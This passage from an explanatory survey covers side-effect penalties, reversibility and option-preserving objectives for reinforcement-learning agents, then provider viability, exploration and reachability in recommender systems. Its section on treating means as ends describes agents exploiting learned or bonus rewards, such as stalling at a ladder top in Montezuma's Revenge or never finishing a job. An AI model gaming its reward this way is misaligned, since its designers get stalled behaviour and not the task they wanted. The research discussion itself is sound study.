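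The experiment used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, so nobody had to specify anything about green cells. The table compares the results with those of PPO, a standard training algorithm, run without any penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
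|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, which penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation in the second and third tasks, but the agent earned less reward. The penalty worked well in those tasks because the agent caused almost every change. In the fourth task, where cells changed by themselves, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

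The method was sensitive to λ. The main experiments raised it gradually to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The main comparison tested agents in the environments they had trained in. When every episode used a new environment, side effects generally increased, although some settings still reduced them without lowering the reward.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the choice of λ by adjusting it while the system runs. It also extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions, not only learned values of auxiliary goals. The adjustment uses conformal methods, which give statistical guarantees from a limited number of observations, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This guarantee is more useful for frequent, minor mistakes than for a disaster that can happen only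 once, because a low average rate still allows a single disaster.

### Keeping a way back and asking for help

A hard constraint removes the need for λ or β, but the agent has to know more before it acts. In one kind of safe exploration, the agent refuses any action that makes returning to its starting state too unlikely. Before it tries an action, it therefore needs a reliable estimate of its chance of getting back. The starting state must also be worth returning to, and the task can't require anything irreversible. If other people are changing the world, the agent again has a reason to stop them.

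Leave No Trace, an algorithm that Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2017, trains one policy to do the task and another to return the environment to its initial state. As Rahaman and colleagues explain, the second policy's estimate of its own success shows when the first is about to do something irreversible. The designer only has to specify what counts as an initial state. But early in training, a low estimate may mean only that the second policy hasn't yet learned how to undo the action. If the agent fails to get back, a person has to reset the environment.

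*When to Ask for Help* presents PAINT, a method that reduces how often an agent asks for a reset. The agent learns a classifier that estimates whether it can get back from its current state, and asks for a reset when it appears unable to. It also learns to avoid states it can't get back from, because entering one earns less than the lowest reward the task can give. In object-manipulation tasks, PAINT needed about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier algorithms.

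The classifier learns from a person's labels, but the person doesn't have to label every state. If the agent can't get back from one state, it can't get back from any later one, so the person can find the point of no return by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains that point, and so on. For a recording of 10,000 steps, this takes about 14 labels.

The paper also proves a limit on how much reward the agent can lose through errors in the classifier, but the limit is very loose. Suppose rewards, including the penalty, span a range of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the classifier is never wrong by more than 0.01. The limit is then 200, although the total discounted rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 100. The evidence that PAINT works is therefore mainly experimental.

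PAINT assumes that the best policy never needs to enter an irreversible state, so it also has difficulty with tasks that require one, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Its agent usually asks for help after it gets stuck. That works when a robot pushes an object off a table, because a person can pick it up, but when people can't reverse the loss either, as with an extinct fish stock, the agent has to ask before it acts.

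### What it costs to reverse an action

An agent can't usefully ask before every action, so it needs a way to decide when to ask. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) base this decision on the cost of undoing the action. They calculate two recovery costs, which they call budgets. The weak budget assumes that recovery goes well and is the cost of undoing whichever outcome of the action is most expensive to undo. The strong budget is the most that recovery could cost, even with bad luck.

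In one example, a shopping agent has an action cost of 10 for returning a delivered item and 1 for every other action. Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1 because the agent can undo it with one action, either removing the item if it is still in the cart or searching again if it has sold out.

To undo an order and get the item back in the cart, the agent has to cancel or return the order, search for the item and add it again. The cost is 3 if the order hasn't shipped and 12 if it has, so the weak budget is 12. But adding the item can fail, in which case the agent has to search and try again. Assuming repeated attempts eventually succeed, recovery is certain, but the cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action without an acceptable strong budget.

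In tests on 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems, the method found a way back for 900. Counting each recovery step as 1, it found a finite strong budget for only 383 of these. For another 506, the policies it found guaranteed recovery, but with no upper limit on the number of steps. It showed that 158 actions were irreversible and couldn't classify the remaining 813.

An agent that asked a person about every action that lacks a finite strong budget would therefore have to ask about 80% of them. Some of those requests would be unnecessary, because the method searches only a restricted set of recovery plans and can miss ones that need a smaller budget. The method also needs a complete list of each action's possible outcomes. Canonaco and colleagues propose it for language-model agents that use software tools, but they tested it only on planning problems, which already include such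 a list, unlike real online shops or company databases.

### Planning when an outcome may be permanent

When outcomes are random, an agent may not know whether an action will be irreversible. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shortcut across ice. The shortcut takes 10 time steps if the ice holds, but half the time the agent falls through and stays there until the episode ends at step 50. The average is therefore 30 steps, which is worse than a 20-step detour.

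The original planner chooses the ice for two reasons. First, it predicts a single future for each plan, the average of all the possible ones. Here that average is a state halfway between crossing and falling, which never happens. Second, it scores a plan by how close the agent ends up to the goal, so an agent stuck in a hole near the goal scores better than one partway along the detour.

Chowdhury and colleagues instead sample eight possible futures for each plan and estimate how long the agent would take to reach the goal from each. The estimate depends on direction, so it is short for falling into a hole and very long for getting out. The system learns this from recordings in which no agent ever gets out, without anyone labelling the falls as failures.

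The new planner reached the goal in 66.8% of trials across nine simulated tasks, compared with 45.4% for the original and 60.0% for the best alternative. On the four tasks where the hazard was the main difficulty, it succeeded in 91.4% of trials. Its success rate on these tasks fell to 70.1% when it used a single predicted future and to 63.4% when it used the ordinary distance to the goal.

The planner can also branch, preparing two continuations and choosing between them after seeing what happens. On the same four tasks, removing this ability lowered success only to 88.9%. Branching adds so little because, as Chowdhury and colleagues prove, it helps only if the agent observes something before the irreversible event that changes what it should do next. If agents on the ice get no warning before they fall, a single fixed plan does just as well, because nothing helps an agent that has fallen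 and all those still on the ice should continue in the same way.

In a contrasting task, one of two doors is locked at random. Guessing takes 14 steps on average, while first checking a switch that shows which door is locked takes 12 in total. With a perfect simulator, branching raised success in this task from 59% to 87%. In the land-use model from economics, information is also useless if it arrives after development.

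The new planner did badly at moving objects. In one task, it succeeded in pushing a block around a pit 13.5% of the time, while the original planner pushed the block straight across and succeeded 37.5% of the time. Although the new planner estimated risk better, it planned only five time steps ahead, which was rarely enough to complete the safe route.

This approach requires recordings that include irreversible failures. In one task, a robot arm broke in 21.6% of the training episodes, which would be expensive outside a simulator. The approach also protects only what the agent needs for its own goal. A vase that breaks along the way doesn't delay the agent, so protecting it would still require a penalty.

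### When open options become the goal

People usually want options for what they can do with them, but an agent rewarded for having options may treat them as valuable in themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much damage confusing means with ends can do. The paper is about reward functions in general, but its argument also applies to a bonus for keeping options open.

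Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The intermediate state is useful only as a way to reach the goal, and staying there forever is the worst possible policy.

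Suppose M is 1,000 and ε is 0.001. An agent that always moves on earns about 1 per step on average, because it spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. The long-run value of the intermediate state is about 997 higher than that of the common state, because the big reward is one step away. If the designer's reward function mixes this long-run value into the true reward with a share of more than about 0.2%, the agent earns more under that function by staying in the intermediate state forever, even though its true reward there is −1 per step.

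Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make this likely. The agent can't collect the real reward often, and it can easily return to, or stay in, a state that is valuable only as a means. They point to agents that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward function based on human feedback. The agents had to climb a ladder to finish the level, but they stayed at the top indefinitely. The learned reward was high there because people had approved of the progress.

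This mistake can arise unintentionally, because people sometimes choose things for their consequences. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge short clips of behaviour partly by what the behaviour leads to, a standard method of learning rewards from those judgements can learn the long-run value of each state instead of its reward.

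A bonus for keeping options open can have the same effect. Suppose an agent gets a single reward of 10 for finishing a job, but finishing it closes off some states, and the agent gets a bonus of 1 for every step those states remain open. At a discount factor of 0.95, waiting forever is worth 20, so the agent never finishes the job. An assistant rewarded for keeping other people's options open could similarly discourage them from ever doing something that uses one up, such as selling a house.

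A defender of penalties can reply that r − β·d doesn't reward the agent for waiting. With the stepwise inaction baseline, d is never negative and is zero when the agent does nothing, so an idle agent receives no reward. The agent in the example would finish the job whenever 10 exceeds β·d. If β is too high, the agent will still do nothing, as the SafeLife agent did, but a designer can notice that and lower β.

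The future-tasks method gives the agent a positive bonus, but Krakovna and colleagues chose its weights so that the agent gains nothing by stalling. The agent gets a fraction 1 − γ of the bonus at each step during the task and the full bonus at the end. If the same options stay open, waiting forever and finishing at once give the same total discounted bonus. The agent still has a reason to leave a task unfinished if finishing it would close off options, as the designers intended, but the task reward can outweigh that reason.

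Another reply draws on a method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. Each state gets a score, and at each step the agent receives extra reward equal to γ times the new state's score minus the old state's score. An agent that goes round in circles gains nothing overall, and the scores don't change the ranking of policies. This makes it safe to reward progress, but it also prevents the method from replacing a penalty. If the best policy under the original reward breaks the vase, it is still the best policy under the new one. A penalty protects the vase only by changing which policy is best, and a badly chosen weight or baseline can make that change harmful.

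## Recommender systems that lose their content providers

A recommender system can lose future options when its content providers leave. Most recommenders send each user to the content they predict the user will like best at that moment. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager et al., 2020) shows how this myopic policy can drive providers away. A niche provider is the best match for only a few users, so its audience may be too small to sustain it. If it leaves, the system has to send those users to something they like less, and no later policy can match them to the missing provider.

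More accurate predictions don't prevent this. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) note in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that even a system that predicts every user's preferences perfectly can distribute attention very unevenly, because a small difference between two items' scores can make a large difference to how many people see each one.

### Six users and three providers

Mladenov and colleagues give an example with three providers, here called A, B and C, and six users who each make one request per period. A provider leaves if it gets fewer than two viewers in a period. A perfect match gives a user a reward of 2, and worse matches give less. Users 3 and 5 each get almost the same reward from two providers. For a small positive ε, user 3 gets 1 + ε from A and 1 − ε from B, and user 5 gets 1 + ε from B and 1 − ε from C. The table compares the myopic policy with a slightly different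 matching.

| User | Myopic policy, first period | Myopic policy, later periods | Alternative, every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (A) | 2 (A) | 2 (A) |
| 2 | 2 (A) | 2 (A) | 2 (A) |
| 3 | 1 + ε (A) | 1 + ε (A) | 1 − ε (B) |
| 4 | 2 (B) | 2 (B) | 2 (B) |
| 5 | 1 + ε (B) | 1 + ε (B) | 1 − ε (C) |
| 6 | 2 (C) | 0 (B) | 2 (C) |
| Total | 10 + 2ε | 8 + 2ε | 10 − 2ε |

Under the myopic policy, C has only one viewer and leaves after the first period. User 6 then gets B, which is worth nothing to them. The alternative policy sends user 5 to C. That would leave B with only one viewer, so the policy also sends user 3 to B. Users 3 and 5 each lose 2ε per period, and user 6 keeps a reward of 2.

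If ε is 0.1, the myopic policy earns 10.2 in the first period and 8.2 in each later one, or 84 over ten periods. The alternative earns 9.8 every period, or 98 in total. In general, the myopic policy earns 4ε more in the first period and 2 − 4ε less in every later one. The alternative is therefore better at any discount factor above 2ε, or 0.2 here, so a platform needs only a little patience to prefer it.

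The total also depends on which users the platform moves. Sending user 3 directly to C would keep all three providers too, but user 3 would get nothing from C and the total would be only 9 + ε.

Sometimes one user bears the whole loss. In a second example, a provider needs ten viewers but is the best match for only nine, so the platform can save it by moving one user to it from a rival. The nine viewers gain ε each in the long run, while the user who moved loses 8ε, so total welfare rises by just ε. Mladenov and colleagues therefore offer a version of their method that also penalises the largest loss to any one user.

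### Matching under a viability constraint

Their remedy is to maximise users' total welfare on the condition that the platform sends viewers to a provider only if it sends enough of them to keep that provider:

maximise Σᵤ E[f(rᵤ)]

subject to π(q, c) > 0 only if Σ Q(q) π(q, c) ≥ ν(c)

Here rᵤ is the series of rewards that user u receives during a period, and f converts it into the user's overall utility. π(q, c) is the share of requests of type q that the platform sends to provider c, and Q(q) is the expected number of such requests. The second sum, over all request types, is c's total audience, and ν(c) is the smallest audience that c will accept. In the six-user example, the constraint rules out the myopic matching because C would get one viewer and needs two.

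The constraint doesn't guarantee that every provider survives, since the platform can satisfy it by sending a provider no users. If a fourth provider also needed two viewers, six users couldn't support all four, and the platform would have to choose which to lose. In viability theory terms, the kernel for keeping all four would be empty. The objective counts only users' welfare, so the platform supports a provider only as far as users benefit.

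Choosing which providers to keep is the hard part of the calculation, because even 50 providers can form about 10¹⁵ sets. Mladenov and colleagues solve an easier problem in which a provider can be partly kept, then round the answer so that each provider is either kept or dropped.

The method was tested in simulations where a user's reward was minus the distance between what the user wanted and what the provider offered, so the best possible welfare was zero. In the skewed version, niche topics had fewer but more loyal users than popular topics.

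| Users' interests | Policy | Average welfare | Viable providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | Myopic | −2.41 | 43.8 |
| Evenly spread | Viability constraint | −1.23 | 48.0 |
| Skewed | Myopic | −5.68 | 34.4 |
| Skewed | Viability constraint | −3.40 | 42.0 |

When users' interests were skewed, the constraint saved between seven and eight providers and removed 40% of the shortfall in welfare. It also raised average welfare in simulations based on film ratings and on Twitter follower data. In the synthetic simulation, some of the best-served users ended up worse off.

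A platform can support niche providers with less loss to users if users care mainly about the first few recommendations they see, because it can use the later ones to support those providers. In one set of simulations, about 47 providers survived when each further recommendation in a period was worth a tenth as much to the user as the one before, compared with 34 when all recommendations counted equally.

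The model assumes that the platform knows exactly what users want, what each provider offers and how large an audience each provider needs. These minimum audiences never change, and the number of requests always matches the forecast. Providers never join, change topics or act strategically. The simulated providers also left according to the same rule the planner used, so the results measure the loss from ignoring such a rule but don't test whether real providers follow it.

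A real platform would also need more users than the minimum required to keep its providers. In the six-user example, C leaves if user 6 stays away for a single period, even under the better matching. Mladenov and colleagues suggest aiming for audiences somewhat above the minimum, but that is impossible in this example because the three providers already need all six users.

A platform with a long horizon may still let providers go. *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026) models a platform that maximises long-run revenue and finds that it gives a provider no traffic unless the provider's capability is above a threshold. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), the need to make money from content makes survival harder for categories with small audiences. A niche provider's departure therefore doesn't by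 itself show that a platform is short-sighted. The platform may have decided that the provider wasn't worth keeping even in the long run, in which case a longer horizon wouldn't change the outcome.

### Providers who adapt

Real providers can also change what they make, so content can disappear without anyone leaving. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies providers who choose their topics strategically. Suppose there are ten providers and 20 users, of whom eleven want the same popular topic and nine each want a different niche topic. Each provider can cover one topic, users look only at the top recommendation, and the platform pays providers per viewer. If all ten providers cover the popular topic, they average 1.1 viewers each. Switching to a niche would bring only one viewer, so nobody switches, and nine users find nothing they want, even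 though one provider per topic would serve all 20.

Yao and colleagues prove that the same crowding happens in this kind of market under any payment scheme with two common features: better content earns more, and total payments never fall when a provider improves. With many providers, welfare is at most K/(K + 1) of the best possible, where K is the number of recommendations a user pays attention to. If K is 1, at least half of the possible welfare is lost.

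They propose dropping the second feature. Under one version of their rule, the platform pays each of the top K providers only for the amount by which its content beats the best content outside the top K. In the example, two equally good providers on the same topic would both earn nothing, so one of them would do better by moving to a niche.

Providers may also just produce less. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models how often providers create content and finds that a recommender designed only to satisfy users can make them less willing to contribute.

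One response is to include providers' interests in the recommender's objective. In *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021) trained a recommender to maximise a weighted sum of the user's utility and the provider's "uplift", which is how much the provider gains from being recommended. Their simulation had 50 users and ten providers, who could make more content, change topics or leave.

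The outcome depended on how recommendations affected provider satisfaction. When each extra recommendation mattered less to providers who already had many, the uplift from a recommendation was largest for small providers, so the recommender promoted them and more providers stayed. With moderate weights on providers, users lost little, and at some settings they gained.

But when satisfaction rose linearly, and faster for some providers than for others, the recommender favoured those whose satisfaction rose fastest. This raised total provider utility but reduced the number of viable providers. Suppose a platform has ten recommendations to give, each worth 1 to provider A or 2 to provider B, and either provider leaves if its total is below 4. Giving all ten to B produces a total utility of 20, but A leaves. Splitting them evenly keeps both providers but lowers the total to 15. Zhan and colleagues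 suggest that a platform that wants to keep providers should reward the recommender for increasing a provider's chance of staying.

A platform can also tell providers what content users want but don't have. In *Content Prompting* (Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier, 2023), a provider sees only its own audience, while the platform can estimate demand for content that nobody has made yet. Suppose a provider expects cookery videos to earn 10 and gardening videos to earn 3, when the true figures are 5 and 8. It tries cookery and earns 5, which is still more than it expects from gardening, so it never finds out that gardening would earn more. In the model, the platform suggests a topic and promises a minimum audience so that the provider is willing to try it. If the platform breaks its promise, the provider trusts later suggestions less.

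This raised average user welfare by 3% to 11%, depending on the simulation, compared with a policy that adapted its matching but gave no such prompts. The simulations had at most ten providers and 100 users. When Prasad and colleagues increased the number of possible topics from 20 to 50, their solver found no workable plan in 12 hours.

### Departed or only undiscovered

A video that the recommender has never shown to the right people is still in the reachable set, because a different policy could show it to them. Once its provider has left and taken it down, no change to the recommender can bring it back. Poor discovery may eventually cause providers to leave, but evidence of one problem isn't evidence of the other, and the main live experiments have measured discovery.

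In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran experiments for Google on one of the largest short-video platforms to find out what a platform gains from exploration, which here means showing people new or little-watched videos to learn who likes them. They measured the *discoverable corpus*, the number of videos that receive more than X positive interactions within a period Y. A video's interactions count only after it has received a set number of positive ones and the system has stopped giving it special exposure. Otherwise, exploration could raise the measure just by showing more videos.

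An ordinary A/B test can't detect a change in the discoverable corpus. The test randomly assigns some users to a new system and others to the old one and compares the two groups, but both groups share the same pool of content. If the new system discovers a good video, the old system can recommend it too, which hides the difference. A small test also has little effect on the pool, because 5% of users can't explore much of a platform's content.

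Su and colleagues therefore used what they call a user-corpus co-diverted experiment, which splits the content as well as the users. For example, one group gets 5% of users and 5% of videos, and another gets a different 5% of each. Users see only their own group's videos. Using equal percentages keeps the number of users per video the same as in a full launch. They often put all of a provider's videos in the same group, so that the provider's success in one group doesn't affect the other.

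Small trials can also miss changes in what providers make. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) notes that providers respond mainly to the system most users see, so a small trial often unfairly favours the existing system. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) also describes a co-diverted test, in which the system selects 200 users to see each new item. The main measure in this test, however, is the number of providers active each day, which is closer to the departures in Mladenov and colleagues' model.

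### What exploration gained

In the main Google experiment, one group's recommender reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos, while the other group's did not. The table shows how many more videos reached each level of success in the group with reserved slots.

| Positive interactions after exploration | Period | Increase in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
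| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The increase was about 50% even for the most successful videos, so exploration also found future hits. The gap between the groups' seven-day counts widened over time, and Su and colleagues found that this was because providers in the exploring group made more videos that found an audience. This is some evidence from a live system that providers respond to exposure. But Su and colleagues didn't report how many providers left, so the experiment doesn't test whether providers leave when their audience falls below a minimum.

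A subtler method ranked videos by a randomly drawn estimate of their appeal, which varied more for videos the system was less sure about. It had a smaller effect, increasing the discoverable corpus by 5.33% at the 100-interaction level and 5.66% at the 1,000-interaction level.

Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger pool of videos by hiding a random share of videos from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell. The drop was larger when more videos were hidden, and it grew over time. They infer that a larger pool would make users more satisfied, but acknowledge that the benefit might level off. When a provider leaves, its videos disappear for everyone, but in this experiment each video was hidden from only some users.

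### What exploration cost

In *Online Matching*, Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) measured how much exploration reduces engagement on YouTube. In one co-diverted experiment, they divided roughly ten million recent videos into ten parts and let 6% of users explore one part. More videos reached an audience, and overall engagement fell by only 0.05%. But the experiment counted how often the system showed each video, and Yi and colleagues note that a system can raise that number by showing more videos regardless of quality. The gain is therefore less convincing than an increase in Su and colleagues' measure.

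In another experiment, a small share of traffic explored and the rest received the best of what it found. When 1% of traffic explored, engagement fell by 0.16% in that share and rose by 0.08% in the rest. When 2% explored a larger set of videos, engagement fell by 0.19% and rose by 0.15%, respectively. Weighted by traffic, the overall gains were about 0.08% and 0.14%. Yi and colleagues also reshuffled the exploring traffic frequently, which spreads the loss among users. In the six-user example, by contrast, users 3 and 5 are worse off in every period.

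Exploration and viability-constrained matching solve different problems. Yi and colleagues explored only recent videos that met minimum quality standards, which gives new work a chance but doesn't guarantee an audience for an established niche provider. In the six-user example, every user's preferences are already known, so exploration would add no information, yet the myopic policy still loses C.

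### Whether a large platform can afford to lose content

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Isolation* that viewers spend less time on exploratory content when they can see fewer providers, even on a platform with billions of items. They tested the co-diverted design with the same recommender in every group, so any difference came from the split. With 10% of viewers in each group, reducing the share of providers those viewers could see from 70% to 10% cut their time on exploratory content by 12.3%. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of providers, that time fell by 29.8%.

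Their explanation is that a recommender shows each user the best match it can find, and the best match in a small pool is usually worse than the best in a large one. How much worse depends on how rare exceptional matches are. If the quality of matches follows an exponential distribution, keeping a share p of n items reduces the quality of the best match by about

ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.577)

Keeping a tenth of the items therefore costs about 16% on a platform with a million items and 11% on one with a billion. But if a few matches are far better than all the others, the loss is about

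1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means that exceptional matches are more common. This formula doesn't contain n. With α = 10, keeping a tenth of the items costs about 21% however large the platform is. Shen and colleagues find that their experiments are consistent with this second case, though they note that it is hard to distinguish from distributions in which size helps very slowly.

Google's two groups had equally reduced pools, so this effect alone doesn't explain the difference between them. But the experiment used a poorer pool than users would have after a full launch, and the gains might be different then.

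Shen and colleagues' model removes providers at random, while a myopic recommender tends to lose those with small audiences. Losing them could have little effect on average engagement but still severely affect people like user 6. Average engagement can also hide losses in one type of content. In the Snap experiments, the effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large as the effect on exploratory content, because the feed also included each viewer's usual personalised content.

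## Recommender systems that narrow what a user can find

A provider can stay on a platform and still be out of a particular user's reach. The platform could show that user anything in its catalogue by changing its policy, but the user doesn't set the policy. Users can click, watch, rate or skip, and what they find depends on how the recommender responds. They can also search, but only for things they already know to look for. A user's choice can therefore shrink while the catalogue stays the same size. It can even shrink while the discoverable corpus grows, because that measure includes videos that find an audience anywhere on the platform.

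### How the feedback loop works

A recommender influences the data it learns from. It shows a user some items, treats the user's clicks as evidence of what they like, and then shows more items of the same kind. The user cannot click on items that are not shown, so the next round of data contains less evidence about whether they like other kinds.

Suppose a user clicks on 60% of the cookery videos they see and 50% of the travel videos. The recommender shows 100 videos a day, starting with 50 of each, then divides each day's feed in proportion to the previous day's clicks. On the first day the user clicks on 30 cookery videos and 25 travel videos, so cookery gets about 55% of the second day's feed. The ratio of cookery to travel grows by a factor of 1.2 every day. After ten days cookery takes up 86% of the feed, and after twenty days 97%, although the user's tastes haven't changed.

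The narrowing depends on two assumptions. The first is that the recommender counts clicks without allowing for how often it showed each topic. If it divided the feed in proportion to click rates instead, cookery would stay at about 55%. The second is that the user never gets bored. If a topic's click rate fell by half a percentage point for each extra percentage point of the feed it took up, the loop would stop when cookery reached 60% of the feed, because the two topics would then have equal click rates.

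A fully myopic recommender can narrow the feed without a feedback loop. It shows only cookery from the start, because cookery has the higher estimated click rate. Using click rates doesn't protect the user here. If the system has underestimated travel, it never shows the travel videos that would correct the mistake, even if the user would click on 70% of them.

Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, also find that the results of earlier simulations and theoretical work depend on how the modeller assumes people behave. These assumptions affect whether a model shows users' choices becoming more alike or popular items crowding out the rest. The paper describes the long-run behaviour of these loops as an open area of study.

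### Whether a user can reach an item at all

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, asked whether a user could do anything to make the system recommend a given item. Answering this doesn't require predicting how people will behave. They define an item as reachable if some allowed change to the user's ratings, such as editing old ratings or rating a new batch of recommended items, would put it among the recommendations. If no allowed change works, the user can't get the item recommended, however much they would enjoy it.

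Matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each film and each user with a list of numbers, can narrow recommendations by accident. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the film's numbers by the user's and adds up the results. Suppose each list has two numbers, one for comedy and one for horror, and the catalogue contains a comedy (2, 0), a horror film (0, 2) and a horror comedy (1, 1). A user with tastes (a, b) gets predicted ratings of 2a, 2b and a + b. The horror comedy's rating is the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. Except in a tie, a system that recommends only its top choice will never recommend the horror comedy, even to people who like both genres.

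Each film's numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Dean and colleagues prove that a film can rank first for some user only if its point is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.

One audit examined models trained on about ten million ratings of 10,681 films by 71,567 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. A film counted as available if the model could recommend it to at least one possible user. For users who had rated fewer than 100 films, about 60% of films were available when the model represented each film with 16 numbers, and about 99% when it used 256 or 512. The true shares may be higher, because the quick test used can miss some available films.

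The unavailable films tended to have fewer ratings and lower average ratings, though some popular films were unavailable too. Dean and colleagues suggest that this could start another loop, in which fewer people rate a film because the system never recommends it, and the film may then become still harder to recommend when the model updates. They leave this to future work, so the audit does not show that the gap grows.

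A larger model makes more films available but is harder for users to steer. A user needs 16 sufficiently different ratings to control all the numbers in a 16-number model, and 512 in a 512-number model. Dean and colleagues therefore also measured what 100 random users could reach by rating five new films, using the 1,000 most-rated films. In this test, users could reach more of the catalogue with the smaller models.

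Users could reach slightly more films by rating five random ones than by rating the five with the highest predicted ratings. Ratings of similar films all push a user's numbers in much the same direction, so a feed full of close matches gives the user few ways to change what the system recommends.

### Maximum reachability

Many recommenders choose partly at random, so an item may have some chance of appearing whatever the user does. Curmei and colleagues extended the definition to cover this. Maximum reachability is the highest probability of seeing item i that user u could bring about with any allowed action a:

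ρ*(u, i) = max over a of P(the system recommends i to u after a)

Like Krakovna and colleagues' undiscounted reachability, ρ* is a maximum over possible behaviour. But for ρ* the maximum is over what the user can do, rather than what the recommender can do, and it covers a single round.

An ε-greedy recommender, for example, shows its top-scoring item with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from the rest. If the user can push an item to the top, its ρ* is 1 − ε. If not, the item can appear only by chance, and its ρ* is ε divided by the number of other items. With 1,001 target items and ε = 0.1, ρ* is 0.9 for an item the user can push to the top and 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001 for any other item. The user would see a particular item of the second kind about once in 10,000 recommendations and could do nothing to make it appear more often.

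Curmei and colleagues combine these probabilities into two measures. *Discovery* describes a user. It is the share of target items whose ρ* is above a threshold, such as the probability that a purely random choice would give. *Availability* describes an item, and is its average ρ* over all the users who could receive it. (Dean and colleagues used the same word for the share of the whole catalogue that someone can reach.)

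In the ε-greedy example, a random choice would show each item with probability 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A user who can push 300 items to the top therefore has a discovery of about 30%. If 40% of users can push a particular item to the top, its availability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.0001, or about 0.36.

Both measures also have a baseline version, which uses the probabilities before the user does anything. If an item has low baseline availability but high best-case availability, users' behaviour is part of the reason it rarely appears. If both availabilities are low, the system itself keeps the item out of reach.

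### What the audit found

Curmei and colleagues applied the measures to three public datasets:

| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 6,040 | 3,706 films | 1,000,209 |
| LastFM | 13,698 | 20,109 music artists | 178,388 |
| Microsoft News | 50,000 | 247 news subcategories | 670,773 |

They tested matrix factorisation on all three. On the film data they also tested a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a user's rating of a film from the user's ratings of similar films. The recommenders chose items at random, with high-scoring items more likely to be chosen.

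In one test, users could give any rating to the ten films the system would otherwise recommend next. The table shows how strongly a film's availability correlated with its average rating. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the films identically.

| Model | Baseline availability | Best-case availability |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.95 | 0.94 |

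Both models favoured highly rated films at baseline. With matrix factorisation, users could overcome much of this bias by choosing their ratings strategically, but with nearest neighbours they could hardly reduce it. The matrix factorisation results for music and news were similar to those for films. However, the bias disappeared when Curmei and colleagues measured popularity by the number of ratings instead of the average rating, so the finding doesn't apply to every kind of unpopular item.

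Under the nearest-neighbour model, rating the next recommendations was also the least effective way to reach other films, because the recommended films are similar to one another and a rating affects only the scores of similar films. Editing past ratings worked best. A user who only responds to new recommendations would therefore have much less influence over what they can reach than one who can edit past ratings.

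In the audit's film data, people who had rated more films had somewhat higher discovery, with a correlation of 0.48 at baseline and 0.53 in the best case. For news, the baseline correlation was only 0.05. The audit didn't find that long-standing users were more confined in either dataset.

Maximum reachability assumes a user who knows how the model works and chooses every rating to bring up one particular item, so a high value doesn't guarantee that ordinary people will find that item. A low value is stronger evidence, because it means no allowed action would make the item likely to be recommended in that round. The user might still reach it over several rounds through intermediate recommendations. The models are also fairly simple and trained on public data, so the percentages are a poor guide to any current video platform.

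### Accuracy and reachability

Curmei and colleagues prove that a recommender using matrix factorisation can predict tastes well without hiding any items. Their method adds a number to each film's list, chosen so that every film's point is equally far from the origin. All the points then lie on the surface of a sphere, where every distinct point is a corner. Each user gets a 0 for the new number, so no prediction changes.

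In the three-film example, the comedy and the horror film are at a distance of 2 from the origin, and the horror comedy is at √2. Adding a third number, 0 for the first two films and √2 for the horror comedy, puts all three at a distance of 2. A user who starts at (1, 1, 0) still gets a predicted rating of 2 for every film. If new ratings move that user to (1, 1, 1), the predictions become 2, 2 and about 3.4, and the horror comedy ranks first for the first time.

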